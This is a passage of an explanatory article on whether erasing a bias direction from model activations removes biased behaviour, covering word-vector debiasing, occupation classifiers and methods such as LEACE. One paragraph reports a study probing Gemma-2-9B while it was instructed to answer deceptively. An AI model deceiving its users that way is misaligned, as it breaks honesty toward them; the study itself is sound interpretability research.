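# Does erasing a detected bias direction remove biased model behaviour?

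## What it means to erase a bias direction, and how its effect is tested

Concept erasure is a family of methods for removing information about an attribute from the internal state of a machine-learning model. The attribute is often a protected one, such as gender or race, and the usual hope is that a model without this information cannot act on it. Erasure has become more relevant in practice as companies and hospitals try out language models for screening job applicants or sorting emergency patients, because audits keep finding that the models' answers can change when a name or pronoun changes. It requires neither retraining the model nor writing a careful instruction for every situation. But removing the information may not stop the biased decisions. Experiments since 2016 have given conflicting answers about whether it does, partly because the researchers erased and measured different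 things.

### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network processes text in stages called layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each piece of the input. In a large model the list has thousands of entries, so an activation is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space along which some attribute varies, and a *subspace* is a set of several independent lines.

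A two-dimensional example shows most of what can go right or wrong. An invented model scores job applicants from an activation h = (h1, h2). The score is h1 + 2·h2, and higher is better. Activations average (1, 0.25) for applicants in group A and (−1, −0.25) for those in group B. Replacing an A-type name with a B-type name on an otherwise unchanged résumé lowers h1 by 2 and does not change h2. So h1 depends on the name, while h2 depends on something else in the application that differs somewhat between the groups.

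To find a direction for group membership, researchers usually average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes this as the standard method. In the example, the difference in means is (2, 0.5). Dividing it by its length gives a vector u of length 1, which the editing formulas need.

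Using the difference in means has a theoretical justification. Nobody knows in advance which weighted sum of the entries a model uses internally to tell the groups apart. The research group EleutherAI proved that every weighted sum that predicts the attribute better than a constant guess must increase along the difference in means. Moving the entries in that direction therefore increases all of these sums, and no other direction does better in the worst case.

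A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from activations. Linear probes, a common kind, compute a weighted sum of the activation entries and compare it with a threshold. A successful probe shows only that the information is present.

### Deleting, resetting and adding

The simplest erasure is projection:

h' = h − (h·u)u

The dot product h·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction u, and the formula subtracts that much, so every input then has the value zero along u. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that when u is the difference in means, this is the smallest edit (among linear maps with an optional constant shift) that removes every linear trace of the attribute. Their proof assumes standardised activations, with mean zero and uncorrelated entries of equal variance. Raw activations rarely meet this assumption. The projection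 still removes the linear trace from them, but it may change the rest of the activation more than necessary.

Zero can also be a strange value for a model to meet. If one group typically sits at 40 along some direction and the other at 44, an activation at 0 resembles neither. The *affine edit* uses a neutral target b in place of zero:

h' = h − (h·u − b)u

Usually b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. Karvonen and Marks apply this edit layer by layer to models reading résumés. They chose it after finding that plain zeroing left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

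*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction s while the model runs:

h' = h + αs

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. Steering moves all applicants by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between them, whereas projection and the affine edit remove their differences along u. With a linear score like the one in the example, steering therefore cannot change any gap in scores. It can change gaps in a real model only because the later layers are not linear.

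Linearity also means that projection and the affine edit leave identical gaps in the example, since their results differ by the same constant for everybody. That constant can still affect who is admitted under a fixed pass mark. If every applicant's h1 were 10 higher, deleting h1 would lower all scores by an extra 10, and a pass mark that used to admit half the applicants might then admit none. The gap in admissions would then vanish simply because nobody was admitted, which has nothing to do with fairness.

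### One example, two deletions

After an edit, a researcher can check whether a probe can still detect the attribute. They can also run a *matched-pair test*, which compares the model's decisions on two inputs that differ only in a group signal, such as the name. A third measure is the *group gap*, the difference in outcomes or error rates between groups whose members may differ in many other ways.

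Before any edit, group A averages 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and group B averages −1.5, so the gap between the groups is 3. Swapping only the name makes a difference of 2.

Deleting the h1 axis, the line along which the name acts, reduces the score to 2·h2. Swapping the name no longer changes the score, so the pair gap is 0. But the groups still average 0.25 and −0.25 on h2, so a group gap of 1 remains, and a probe can still use h2 to guess the group better than chance.

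Deleting the difference in means, (2, 0.5), moves both group averages to (0, 0), so the group gap is 0. No linear probe can now beat guessing, which *LEACE* (2023) proves is true exactly when the group means are equal. But the name still affects the score. Changing a B-type name to an A-type name moves the activation by (2, 0). The deletion removes the part of that shift that lies along (2, 0.5), which is (1.88, 0.47), and leaves (0.12, −0.47). The remaining shift changes the score by 0.12 − 0.94, or about −0.82, whereas the same name change raised the score by 2 before the deletion.

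The bias reverses because the difference in means mixes the name with whatever h2 measures. Averaged over the group, the new penalty on the name exactly offsets the advantage group A keeps from h2.

Steering only one group overshoots in the same way. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that the least disruptive way to match one group's mean to the other's is to add the difference between the means. If names identify the groups perfectly, adding (2, 0.5) to the representation of every applicant with a B-type name closes the group gap, but having an A-type name then lowers an applicant's score by a full point.

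| Edit | Can a linear probe read the group? | Pair gap (A minus B) | Group gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Delete the h1 axis | Yes, from h2 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete the difference in means | No | −0.82 | 0 |
| Add (2, 0.5) to group B only | No | −1 | 0 |

The choice of direction therefore determines which test the model passes. In this example, no linear edit can bring both gaps to zero without giving every applicant the same score, because the name shift and the difference in means point in different directions, and in two dimensions a score that doesn't change along either direction can't change at all. With thousands of dimensions there is more room to close both gaps and still tell applicants apart, but how much more depends on how far the information about the group overlaps with the information the task needs.

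### Why a probe cannot settle the matter

A probe may fail after an erasure because the test is weak, even if the attribute is still present. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured probes on six language models by AUC. This is the chance that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was close to 1.0 when every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman", but fell to between 0.55 and 0.75 when only about three sentences in ten did.

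Their theory explains the drop. If a fraction p of the texts carries a marker and the two groups are well separated, the best possible AUC is about ½ + p(2 − p)/2, or 0.755 for p = 0.3. In their model of the problem, a nonlinear probe cannot do better. So a small sample of mostly neutral text can produce a null result even when the language model encodes a lot of gender information.

A nonlinear probe might still detect the attribute when a linear one cannot. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) aims for a stricter standard, an encoding that is statistically independent of the attribute.

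The opposite mistake is to assume that what a probe can read, the model must be using. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small networks to complete strings of nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, yet on the harder versions of the task, deleting the depth direction cost no accuracy at all. Blocking the single link through which a closing bracket looks up its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. (Further tests suggested that the readable geometry does help to form that link, so "unused" would be too strong a word.)

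Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split in a full-sized language model, Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a separate network to break the model's activations into *sparse autoencoder features*, which are directions meant to be interpretable. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with a truth probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing such shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. Neither experiment concerns social bias, but the same caution applies to erasing a bias direction, which can stop a probe from working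 while acting mostly on directions that had little to do with the model's decision.

### Matched pairs and whole groups

Matched pairs come from the study of human employers. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces the design to a 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent out fictitious résumés under names that suggested different races and counted the callbacks. The design has the advantage of holding qualifications constant, but a name rarely signals only one attribute, since it may also suggest class or age.

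The pair test and the group gap can give very different results, as Young and Matthews (2026) show in *EQUITRIAGE*. They gave five language models 9,346 pairs of emergency-department cases, identical except for the patient's gender and first name, and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super assigned women and men one of the two most urgent levels at rates only 0.7 percentage points apart, but it gave the two versions of a case different levels in 43.8 per cent of the pairs.

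That second figure needs care because much of Nemotron's flipping is probably instability rather than bias. Young and Matthews had decided beforehand that a flip rate above 15 per cent would indicate systematic bias. But when they stripped out name, age and gender, which should make the two texts of a pair the same, Nemotron's answers still differed in 63.5 per cent of pairs.

The direction of the flips is more informative than their frequency. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer in only 12 per cent of pairs, but it rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male one. When the identifying details were removed, it flipped about as often, but the ratio fell to 1.00. A pair test of an erasure therefore needs a signed average, like the −0.82 above, and a measure of how inconsistent the model's answers are.

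There are several kinds of group gap, including differences in how often each group gets the favourable decision and in how often the model is wrong about each group. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of each group that truly merit the favourable decision. When these shares differ, closing the first gap can open the second. If a model gives both groups the favourable decision equally often, their error rates must add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|.

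In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) re-encoded standard datasets so that group membership was nearly unreadable, a more thorough treatment than deleting a direction. On the Adult income data, the gap between groups in favourable predictions shrank from 0.40 to 0.04, but the gap in error rates grew from 0.28 to 0.40. On a Dutch dataset, the gap in favourable predictions shrank from 0.30 to 0.01, while the gap in error rates grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Overall predictive performance fell on both datasets.

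### Direct effects and proxies

The group gap of 3 in the example has two sources. The name shifts h1 by 2, which adds 2 to the score. This is the *direct effect*, the change in the decision when the group signal changes and everything else stays fixed. The groups also differ by 0.5 on h2, which has a weight of 2 in the score, so this difference adds the remaining 1. If h2 responds to a feature correlated with group membership, such as a college or a neighbourhood, that feature is a *proxy*, and the added 1 is an effect through a proxy. A name is strictly a proxy too, since no experimenter can change a person's race, but in a matched-pair test the name stands in for the group, so the term is more useful for the other features. The *mechanism* of a bias is the chain of computation by which the name or a proxy changes the decision.

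Whether the gap of 1 that remains after deleting the h1 axis is unfair depends on what h2 tracks, which can't be read from the numbers. If h2 tracks relevant experience, many people would accept the model's part in the gap. But if it tracks a postcode that predicts nothing about the job, the model is still disadvantaging the same people, through h2 instead of h1.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses the classic case of graduate admissions at Berkeley. Women had a lower admission rate overall because they applied to more competitive departments, but after adjustment for department their rate was slightly higher than men's. The paper calls department choice a "resolving variable" if one accepts it as a legitimate route from gender to the decision, and whether to accept it is a judgement about the world. It also proves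 that no criterion computed only from group membership, features, predictions and outcomes can determine in general whether a predictor discriminates through routes that nobody has accepted as legitimate, because two different causal structures can produce the same statistics.

Even a direct test of a proxy needs a standard of comparison. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had four models choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. The proxy fields varied with a hidden group label, and Wu and Xiao controlled how well those fields predicted risk. When the fields did not predict risk, switching them to the other group's values still shifted the models' choices by 21 to 29 percentage points, while the choices of a regression fitted to the same eighty examples did not change.

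For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the shift was 24 points when the fields were uninformative and 21 points when they were informative enough to move the regression by 23. This nearly identical behaviour was roughly justified only in the second case. Erasing the fields' influence would correct an error in the first case but discard useful medical information in the second.

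## Word vectors: the gender direction removed in 2016 and what was left

The idea of deleting a bias direction became widely known through word vectors, also called word embeddings. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and much of the language software of the 2010s took these vectors as input. Programs such as word2vec produce them from a large body of text, giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Each word gets one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in.

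Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so arithmetic can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to ...". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the same arithmetic on vectors trained on Google News also produced the analogy in their title.

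### Ten word pairs and one direction

To find a gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each of ten pairs, such as she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. They then computed the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. Using several pairs guards against the quirks of any one pair, such as "man" also being a verb and an exclamation. Among the occupations, homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper and protege lay furthest towards "he".

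Their method, *hard debiasing*, has two steps. The first neutralises every word that is not gendered by definition. It projects the gender direction g out of the word's vector and rescales the result to length 1.

The second step equalises pairs such as grandmother and grandfather, which should stay distinguishable by gender but by nothing else. Let μ be the average of the two vectors and ν what remains of μ once its component along g is gone. The new vectors are

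ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

"Grandmother" and "grandfather" now differ only along the gender direction g, and a neutralised word such as "babysit" has no component along g. "Babysit" is therefore equally close to both.

For the main test, a program generated the 150 strongest she–he analogies, and ten American crowd workers judged each one. At least half of the workers called 19 per cent of the analogies stereotyped, among them sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. After hard debiasing, the share fell to 6 per cent. The number of appropriate analogies, such as queen–king, stayed about the same, and scores on standard tests of vector quality barely changed. Hard debiasing also changed the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to ..." from "nurse" to "physician".

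The doctor analogy is weaker evidence than it seems. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual analogy programs cannot return any word in the question, which ruled out "doctor" as an answer. When they removed this restriction, the standard formula completed "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." with "doctor", and the analogy in the 2016 title with "computer programmer". The count of 150 analogies is more reliable, because nobody picked the questions by hand and the same rules applied before and after the gender direction was removed. However, the formula behind the count is sensitive to its settings. By varying the vocabulary size and a similarity threshold, Nissim and colleagues got answers to the doctor question that included "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" and "doctors".

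Bolukbasi and colleagues also described an *indirect bias* between words that are both supposed to be gender-neutral. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. Debiasing moved "receptionist" and "waitress" out of the five occupations nearest the softball end of the line from "softball" to "football", though "bookkeeper" stayed. They had no ground truth for how much of the similarity between two words is due to gender, so they offered this only as a promising sign. They concluded that applications could use the new vectors without amplifying gender bias, but did not test any.

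### The words that stayed together

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for the indirect bias. They took the 500 supposedly neutral words that leaned furthest towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned furthest towards "she". They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the debiased vectors for these words into two groups, without using gender labels. The groups matched the original male and female lists with 92.5 per cent accuracy.

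A second test measured what share of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. This share still correlated strongly with the word's own original lean. In a third test, a nonlinear classifier was trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words and then predicted the original lean of 4,000 others. Gonen and Goldberg also ran all the tests on GN-GloVe, a set of vectors from 2018 whose training pushed gender into a single coordinate that users could then drop.

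| Test | Hard debiasing: before | After | GN-GloVe: ordinary training | Gender-neutral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The geometry explains why so little changed. The similarity of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, which splits into a part along g and a part from all the other dimensions:

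w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥

Neutralising deletes the first term and leaves the second unchanged apart from the rescaling. The first term is usually tiny. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that 327 occupation words had an average absolute component of 0.08 along g, so for two typical occupations the first term is about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.006, on a scale where identical words score 1. "Receptionist" and "softball" have little in common besides gender, so neutralising noticeably reduces their similarity, but "nurse" and "receptionist" share many contexts and stay nearly as similar as before.

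Those shared contexts also reflect the stereotype. If newspapers write about nurses, receptionists and caregivers in similar terms, and about captains and architects in different ones, the vectors of the two groups will differ in many dimensions. The component along g is a good indicator of a word's gender association, but removing it leaves the other dimensions intact, much as deleting h1 left h2 in the worked example.

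These figures show that a program could learn from the debiased vectors which words had a male bias before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg gave the example of a résumé classifier that learns to prefer men through stereotyped words in past hiring data, but they didn't train one. The figures do not measure how much *unfair* association is left, because the tests used the most strongly gendered words, and some of those belong together for reasons unrelated to stereotypes ("bra" and "breastfeeding" were among the most female).

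### A proof, and what it covers

A few months later, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) defended the 2016 method in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. They proved that, under certain conditions, projection gives the same vectors as training on text with no gender bias.

The proof starts from the fact that word2vec and similar programs implicitly factorise a table M, which records how strongly each word is associated with each context word. An entry in the table is a dot product between a word vector and a context vector. If the factorisation is exact and context vectors are just word vectors multiplied by a constant λ, then for any word w

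M(w, man) − M(w, woman) = λ w·(man − woman)

Projection sets the right-hand side to zero, so the edited vector for "door" is the one that would have come from text in which "door" is associated equally with "man" and "woman".

The guarantee covers only the word pairs that define the direction. A vector neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policeman" over "policewoman" if that pair differs in some other way, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested this as a reason Gonen and Goldberg could still form their clusters. The proof also requires projecting out the full span of the pair differences from vectors that have not been rescaled. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a single principal component and rescaled everything to length 1, so strictly the theorem supports a modified version of their method.

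The two sides therefore disagree more about the definition of bias than about the facts. Gonen and Goldberg called hard debiasing a perfect solution for removing the gender direction from neutral words, but they objected that neutrality towards a list of gendered words is too weak a standard.

Ethayarajh and colleagues did find a practical fault in the 2016 procedure. The classifier that chose which words to leave alone, because they were gendered by definition, included "wolf cub" and missed "godfather". On a fixed set of strongly gendered analogies, debiasing with this list kept 80 per cent of the stereotyped ones and only 16.5 per cent of the appropriate ones. With a better rule for choosing the words and the same projection, debiasing kept 36.7 per cent of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9 per cent of the appropriate ones. The first pair of figures is hard to reconcile with the crowd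 workers' 6 per cent, though the two tests drew their analogies differently.

### Debiased vectors in working systems

None of this shows how a program behaves when it makes decisions with the edited vectors. A common test uses coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built a set of sentences called WinoBias, in which a pronoun refers to a person known only by occupation. Three kinds of system scored an average of 21.1 points higher on F1, an accuracy measure out of 100, when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the job. Debiased vectors and augmented training data together removed the gap, so this result doesn't show how much the vectors contributed.

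Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, tested the vectors in isolation. Hard debiasing reduced the gap from 29.0 to 19.7 points on the harder sentences, and from 15.2 to 2.3 on sentences where grammar also indicates the answer. They suspected that word frequency was distorting the gender direction. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" and retrained, the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for "man" and "woman". Removing a component related to frequency before debiasing reduced the gaps to 7.7 and 0.9 points respectively.

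Hard debiasing widened a gender gap in another application. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019), Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (the first author of the 2016 paper) trained a network to guess people's occupations from short biographies. The difference between men and women in how often the network recognised the correct occupation rose from 0.091 with ordinary vectors to 0.119 with debiased ones.

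The gap widened because the edit left gendered words alone. About 95 per cent of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, noisy gender components had partly obscured "he" and "she". Removing those components gave the network a clearer signal of the person's gender. When Prost and colleagues projected and equalised all words, including "he" and "she", the gap fell to 0.069 with almost no loss of accuracy. Projecting all words without equalising them gave 0.103, still worse than no edit. Merging each gendered pair into one average vector, without any projection, gave 0.080. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from giving "he" and "she" the same vector.

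Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, tested how far the 2016 guarantee extends by using sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". A system that links "beautiful" with "nurse" through their shared female associations will do better on this sentence than on one where the doctor is the beautiful one. Hard debiasing cut the performance gap on ordinary WinoBias sentences from 29.0 to 7.4 points, but only from 17.4 to 14.3 on the new sentences.

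The vectors showed the same split. Hard debiasing reduced the association between adjectives like "beautiful" and explicitly gendered words from 0.069 to zero, as the method guarantees, but the adjectives' association with stereotyped occupations fell only from 0.064 to 0.047. A later method that erases many directions one after another left a larger gap on the new sentences than no edit (22.4 points).

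Dawkins's system also used a second set of vectors, which she left unedited, so some of the remaining bias may have come through those. Even with those vectors, GN-GloVe combined with training data in which she had swapped the gendered words reduced the gap on the new sentences to 2.4. The same swapped data combined with hard debiasing gave a gap of 27.0, and when results vary this much, a difference of a few points between methods means little. The contrast between 7.4 and 14.3 still fits the proof, since its guarantee is about gendered words and these sentences have none.

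### Does bias in the vectors predict bias in the application?

Most researchers had been judging debiasing methods by the vectors alone, usually with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each target word, WEAT takes the average similarity to a list of male words and subtracts the average similarity to a list of female words. It then compares the results for two sets of target words, such as words about science and words about art.

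Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predicted bias in applications. They made word vectors more or less biased, either by removing some stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by using Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves the trained vectors of chosen words closer together or further apart. They used each set of vectors to train systems for coreference in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish, then measured how precision and recall differed between groups.

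WEAT did not correlate consistently with bias. In coreference, it had a moderate positive correlation with bias for word2vec vectors and none for fastText, a program that also uses fragments of words. English hate speech showed no overall correlation, although for recall the correlation was moderately positive under Attract-Repel and moderately negative under thinning. Gender bias in Spanish hate speech had no positive correlation with WEAT under any condition.

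Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left hard debiasing out of their comparison because it doesn't change which words cluster together, so they expected it to improve WEAT scores without changing application bias. Wang and colleagues' coreference results are evidence against that expectation, at least for sentences with pronouns.

The correlation was missing partly because the tests covered different subjects. One of the WEAT word lists concerns mathematics and art, whereas WinoBias concerns occupations. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors, using word lists drawn from the application tests both to alter the vectors and to measure them. The correlation between WEAT and coreference bias rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the old lists.

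Matching the words did not help with hate speech, where correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao tentatively suggest that this is because coreference bias depends on links between particular words, as WEAT does, while a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a message hateful. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a WEAT score of zero is safe, since vectors that scored zero still produced a coreference gap of about 10 points.

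### From fixed vectors to language models

Language models have since replaced fixed word vectors in most applications. In a language model, the activation for "nurse" depends on the rest of the sentence and changes from layer to layer, so there is no single table of vectors to correct once and distribute. Erasing a direction requires changing the activations as the model runs, or the weights that produce them.

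Researchers still study the associations that worried Gonen and Goldberg. *Guilt by Association* (2026) describes tests that give models a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and check whether the written response and the next-word probabilities favour one gender.

Matching measurements has also remained a problem. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure of gender bias in language models. The measure had correlated strongly with the models' behaviour when both were measured on the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in behaviour when it was computed on WinoBias instead.

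## Occupation classifiers: erasing gender from biographies

Prost and colleagues found their widened gender gap in the task of predicting a person's occupation from a short biography, which has since become a standard test of erasure. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built a large dataset for this task in *Bias in Bios* (2019), with online recruiting in mind. Software that sorts profiles for recruiters has to identify people's occupations, and a surgeon misclassified as a nurse may never hear about a surgical job. The task is a more direct test than word similarity because each prediction is about a real person and is either right or wrong.

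### The biographies and the gap

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched a public archive of web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. This gave them 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which limits the data to men and women. They cut the opening sentence, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

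Their measure of bias starts from the *true positive rate*, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places there. The gap for occupation y is

gap(y) = P(prediction is y | woman in y) − P(prediction is y | man in y)

One of their classifiers used only a list of the words in each biography. It correctly identified 71 per cent of male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 points. Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 per cent of those the classifier identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller proportion of women than there really is.

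Other occupations followed the same pattern. The more women an occupation had, the more the gap favoured women, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 for three kinds of classifier (using word lists, averaged word vectors or a recurrent neural network).

Later papers condense the 28 gaps into their root mean square:

G = √(average of gap(y)² over all occupations)

A G of 0.18 means the rates for men and women typically differ by about 18 percentage points. Squaring hides which gender is worse off and gives the largest gaps extra weight.

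De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a matched-pair test, deleting first names and swapping words such as "he" and "she". The swap changed the predicted occupation for 5.5 per cent of biographies when the classifier used word lists, 12.2 per cent when it used averaged vectors and 4.6 per cent when it used a recurrent network. Some of the errors followed gender stereotypes. The word-list classifier recognised some female rappers only after the swap, and it had originally labelled 14.7 per cent of them as models.

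### Deleting the gender words

De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and eleven pronouns and titles, such as "she" and "ms", from the biographies and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy barely changed and the gender gaps shrank, but they remained very large for some occupations. The correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

The scrubbed text still revealed gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from it, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. The word-list version was right 65.5 per cent of the time and the recurrent network 68.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Because each occupation was balanced, the classifiers could not have beaten chance by using occupation alone.

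The gender network put most weight on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation network also put more weight on "women" for every occupation after the pronouns were removed. This suggests that it used such words as proxies for gender, but the weights alone aren't proof, since "women" also received weight in occupations with almost no gap.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that the remaining differences may arise because men and women describe themselves differently or specialise in different things within an occupation. In the worked example, scrubbing corresponds to deleting h1, the effect of the name, and keeping h2.

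### Projecting out one classifier after another

No list of forbidden words can cover every indirect cue. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed gender from the activations instead, with a method called *iterative nullspace projection*. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations x. Its weights form a vector w, which one can scale to length 1.
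2. Project w out of every activation: x' = x − (x·w)w. The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for everybody, so it can no longer tell men from women. (The nullspace of a classifier is the set of activations for which this sum is zero.)
3. Train a new classifier on x'. It has to use a direction at right angles to w. Project that direction out as well.
4. Stop when no new linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

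Unlike the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, this method needs no hand-picked word pairs, and it repeats until a linear classifier can no longer detect gender. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network could still predict it with 85 per cent accuracy.

This many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference in means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the word vectors less.

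Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to an occupation classifier by splitting it into an encoder, which turns a biography into an activation, and a last linear layer, which predicts the occupation from that activation. They froze the encoder, applied the projection to its output and retrained only the last layer. They reasoned that because this layer is linear, it could not use gender information that no linear classifier could find.

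They also changed the first step, training the gender classifier in each round only on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation. They did this because the gap in true positive rates compares men and women within one occupation, and gender may be detectable from the activations for nurses' biographies even if it is not detectable across the whole dataset.

With averaged word vectors, G fell from 0.184 to 0.089. Removing up to 300 directions from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, lowered G from 0.184 to 0.095. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.883 to 0.470 for BERT. For averaged vectors it fell to 0.425, well below the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues had reached by scrubbing, even though the pronouns and names were still in the text.

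About half the gap remained, and accuracy fell by more than five points with both kinds of activation. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that their method removes linear information about an attribute and is not designed to guarantee any measure of fairness.

They tested more directly how much erasure reduces accuracy, using tweets. The classifier had to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and they erased whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common in happy and sad tweets, erasure reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76 to 75 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones were in African American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent.

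Part of that loss was inevitable, because a classifier could reach 80 per cent accuracy on the unbalanced data using dialect alone. But 67 per cent is also below the 75 per cent that the erased classifier reached on balanced data, so the projection probably removed some information about sentiment as well.

### One formula in place of many rounds

*LEACE* replaces the repeated training with a single calculation. It relies on the condition from the worked example, that linear probes do no better than guessing if and only if the groups have equal means. Equal means are sufficient because, for the usual (convex) measures of error, a linear probe's average error on a group is at least its error at the group's average activation. If all groups have the same average activation, the probe can't do better than giving everybody the same answer.

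Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. In general form it is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. W rescales the activations so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions that then correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, this simplifies to

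r(x) = x − c(x)δ, with c(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference between the group means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. On average, c(x) is exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other, so subtracting c(x) times δ cancels the difference in means.

The result is the same as deleting the component along δ, as ordinary projection does, and then replacing it with the best linear prediction from the rest of the activation. The rest has the same mean in both groups, so the prediction does too, and it doesn't help a linear probe tell the groups apart. The activation also stays closer to its original value than it would under projection alone.

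On BERT activations of the biographies, LEACE reduced G from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. These results look better than those of nullspace projection on every measure, but they apparently come from running the old occupation classifier on the edited activations. Refitting the classifier to those activations raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but also raised G to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the reduction in G.

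Retraining presumably has this effect because it fits the new classifier to whatever features still predict occupation in the training data. Some of those features differ between male and female surgeons, for example, and the new classifier can give them more weight to make up for the erased direction.

### An unreadable gender and an almost unchanged gap

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) measured both the gender probe and the occupation gap. Their method, R-LACE, trains a gender classifier to reduce its error and a projection to increase that error. The researchers retrained the last layer after every erasure.

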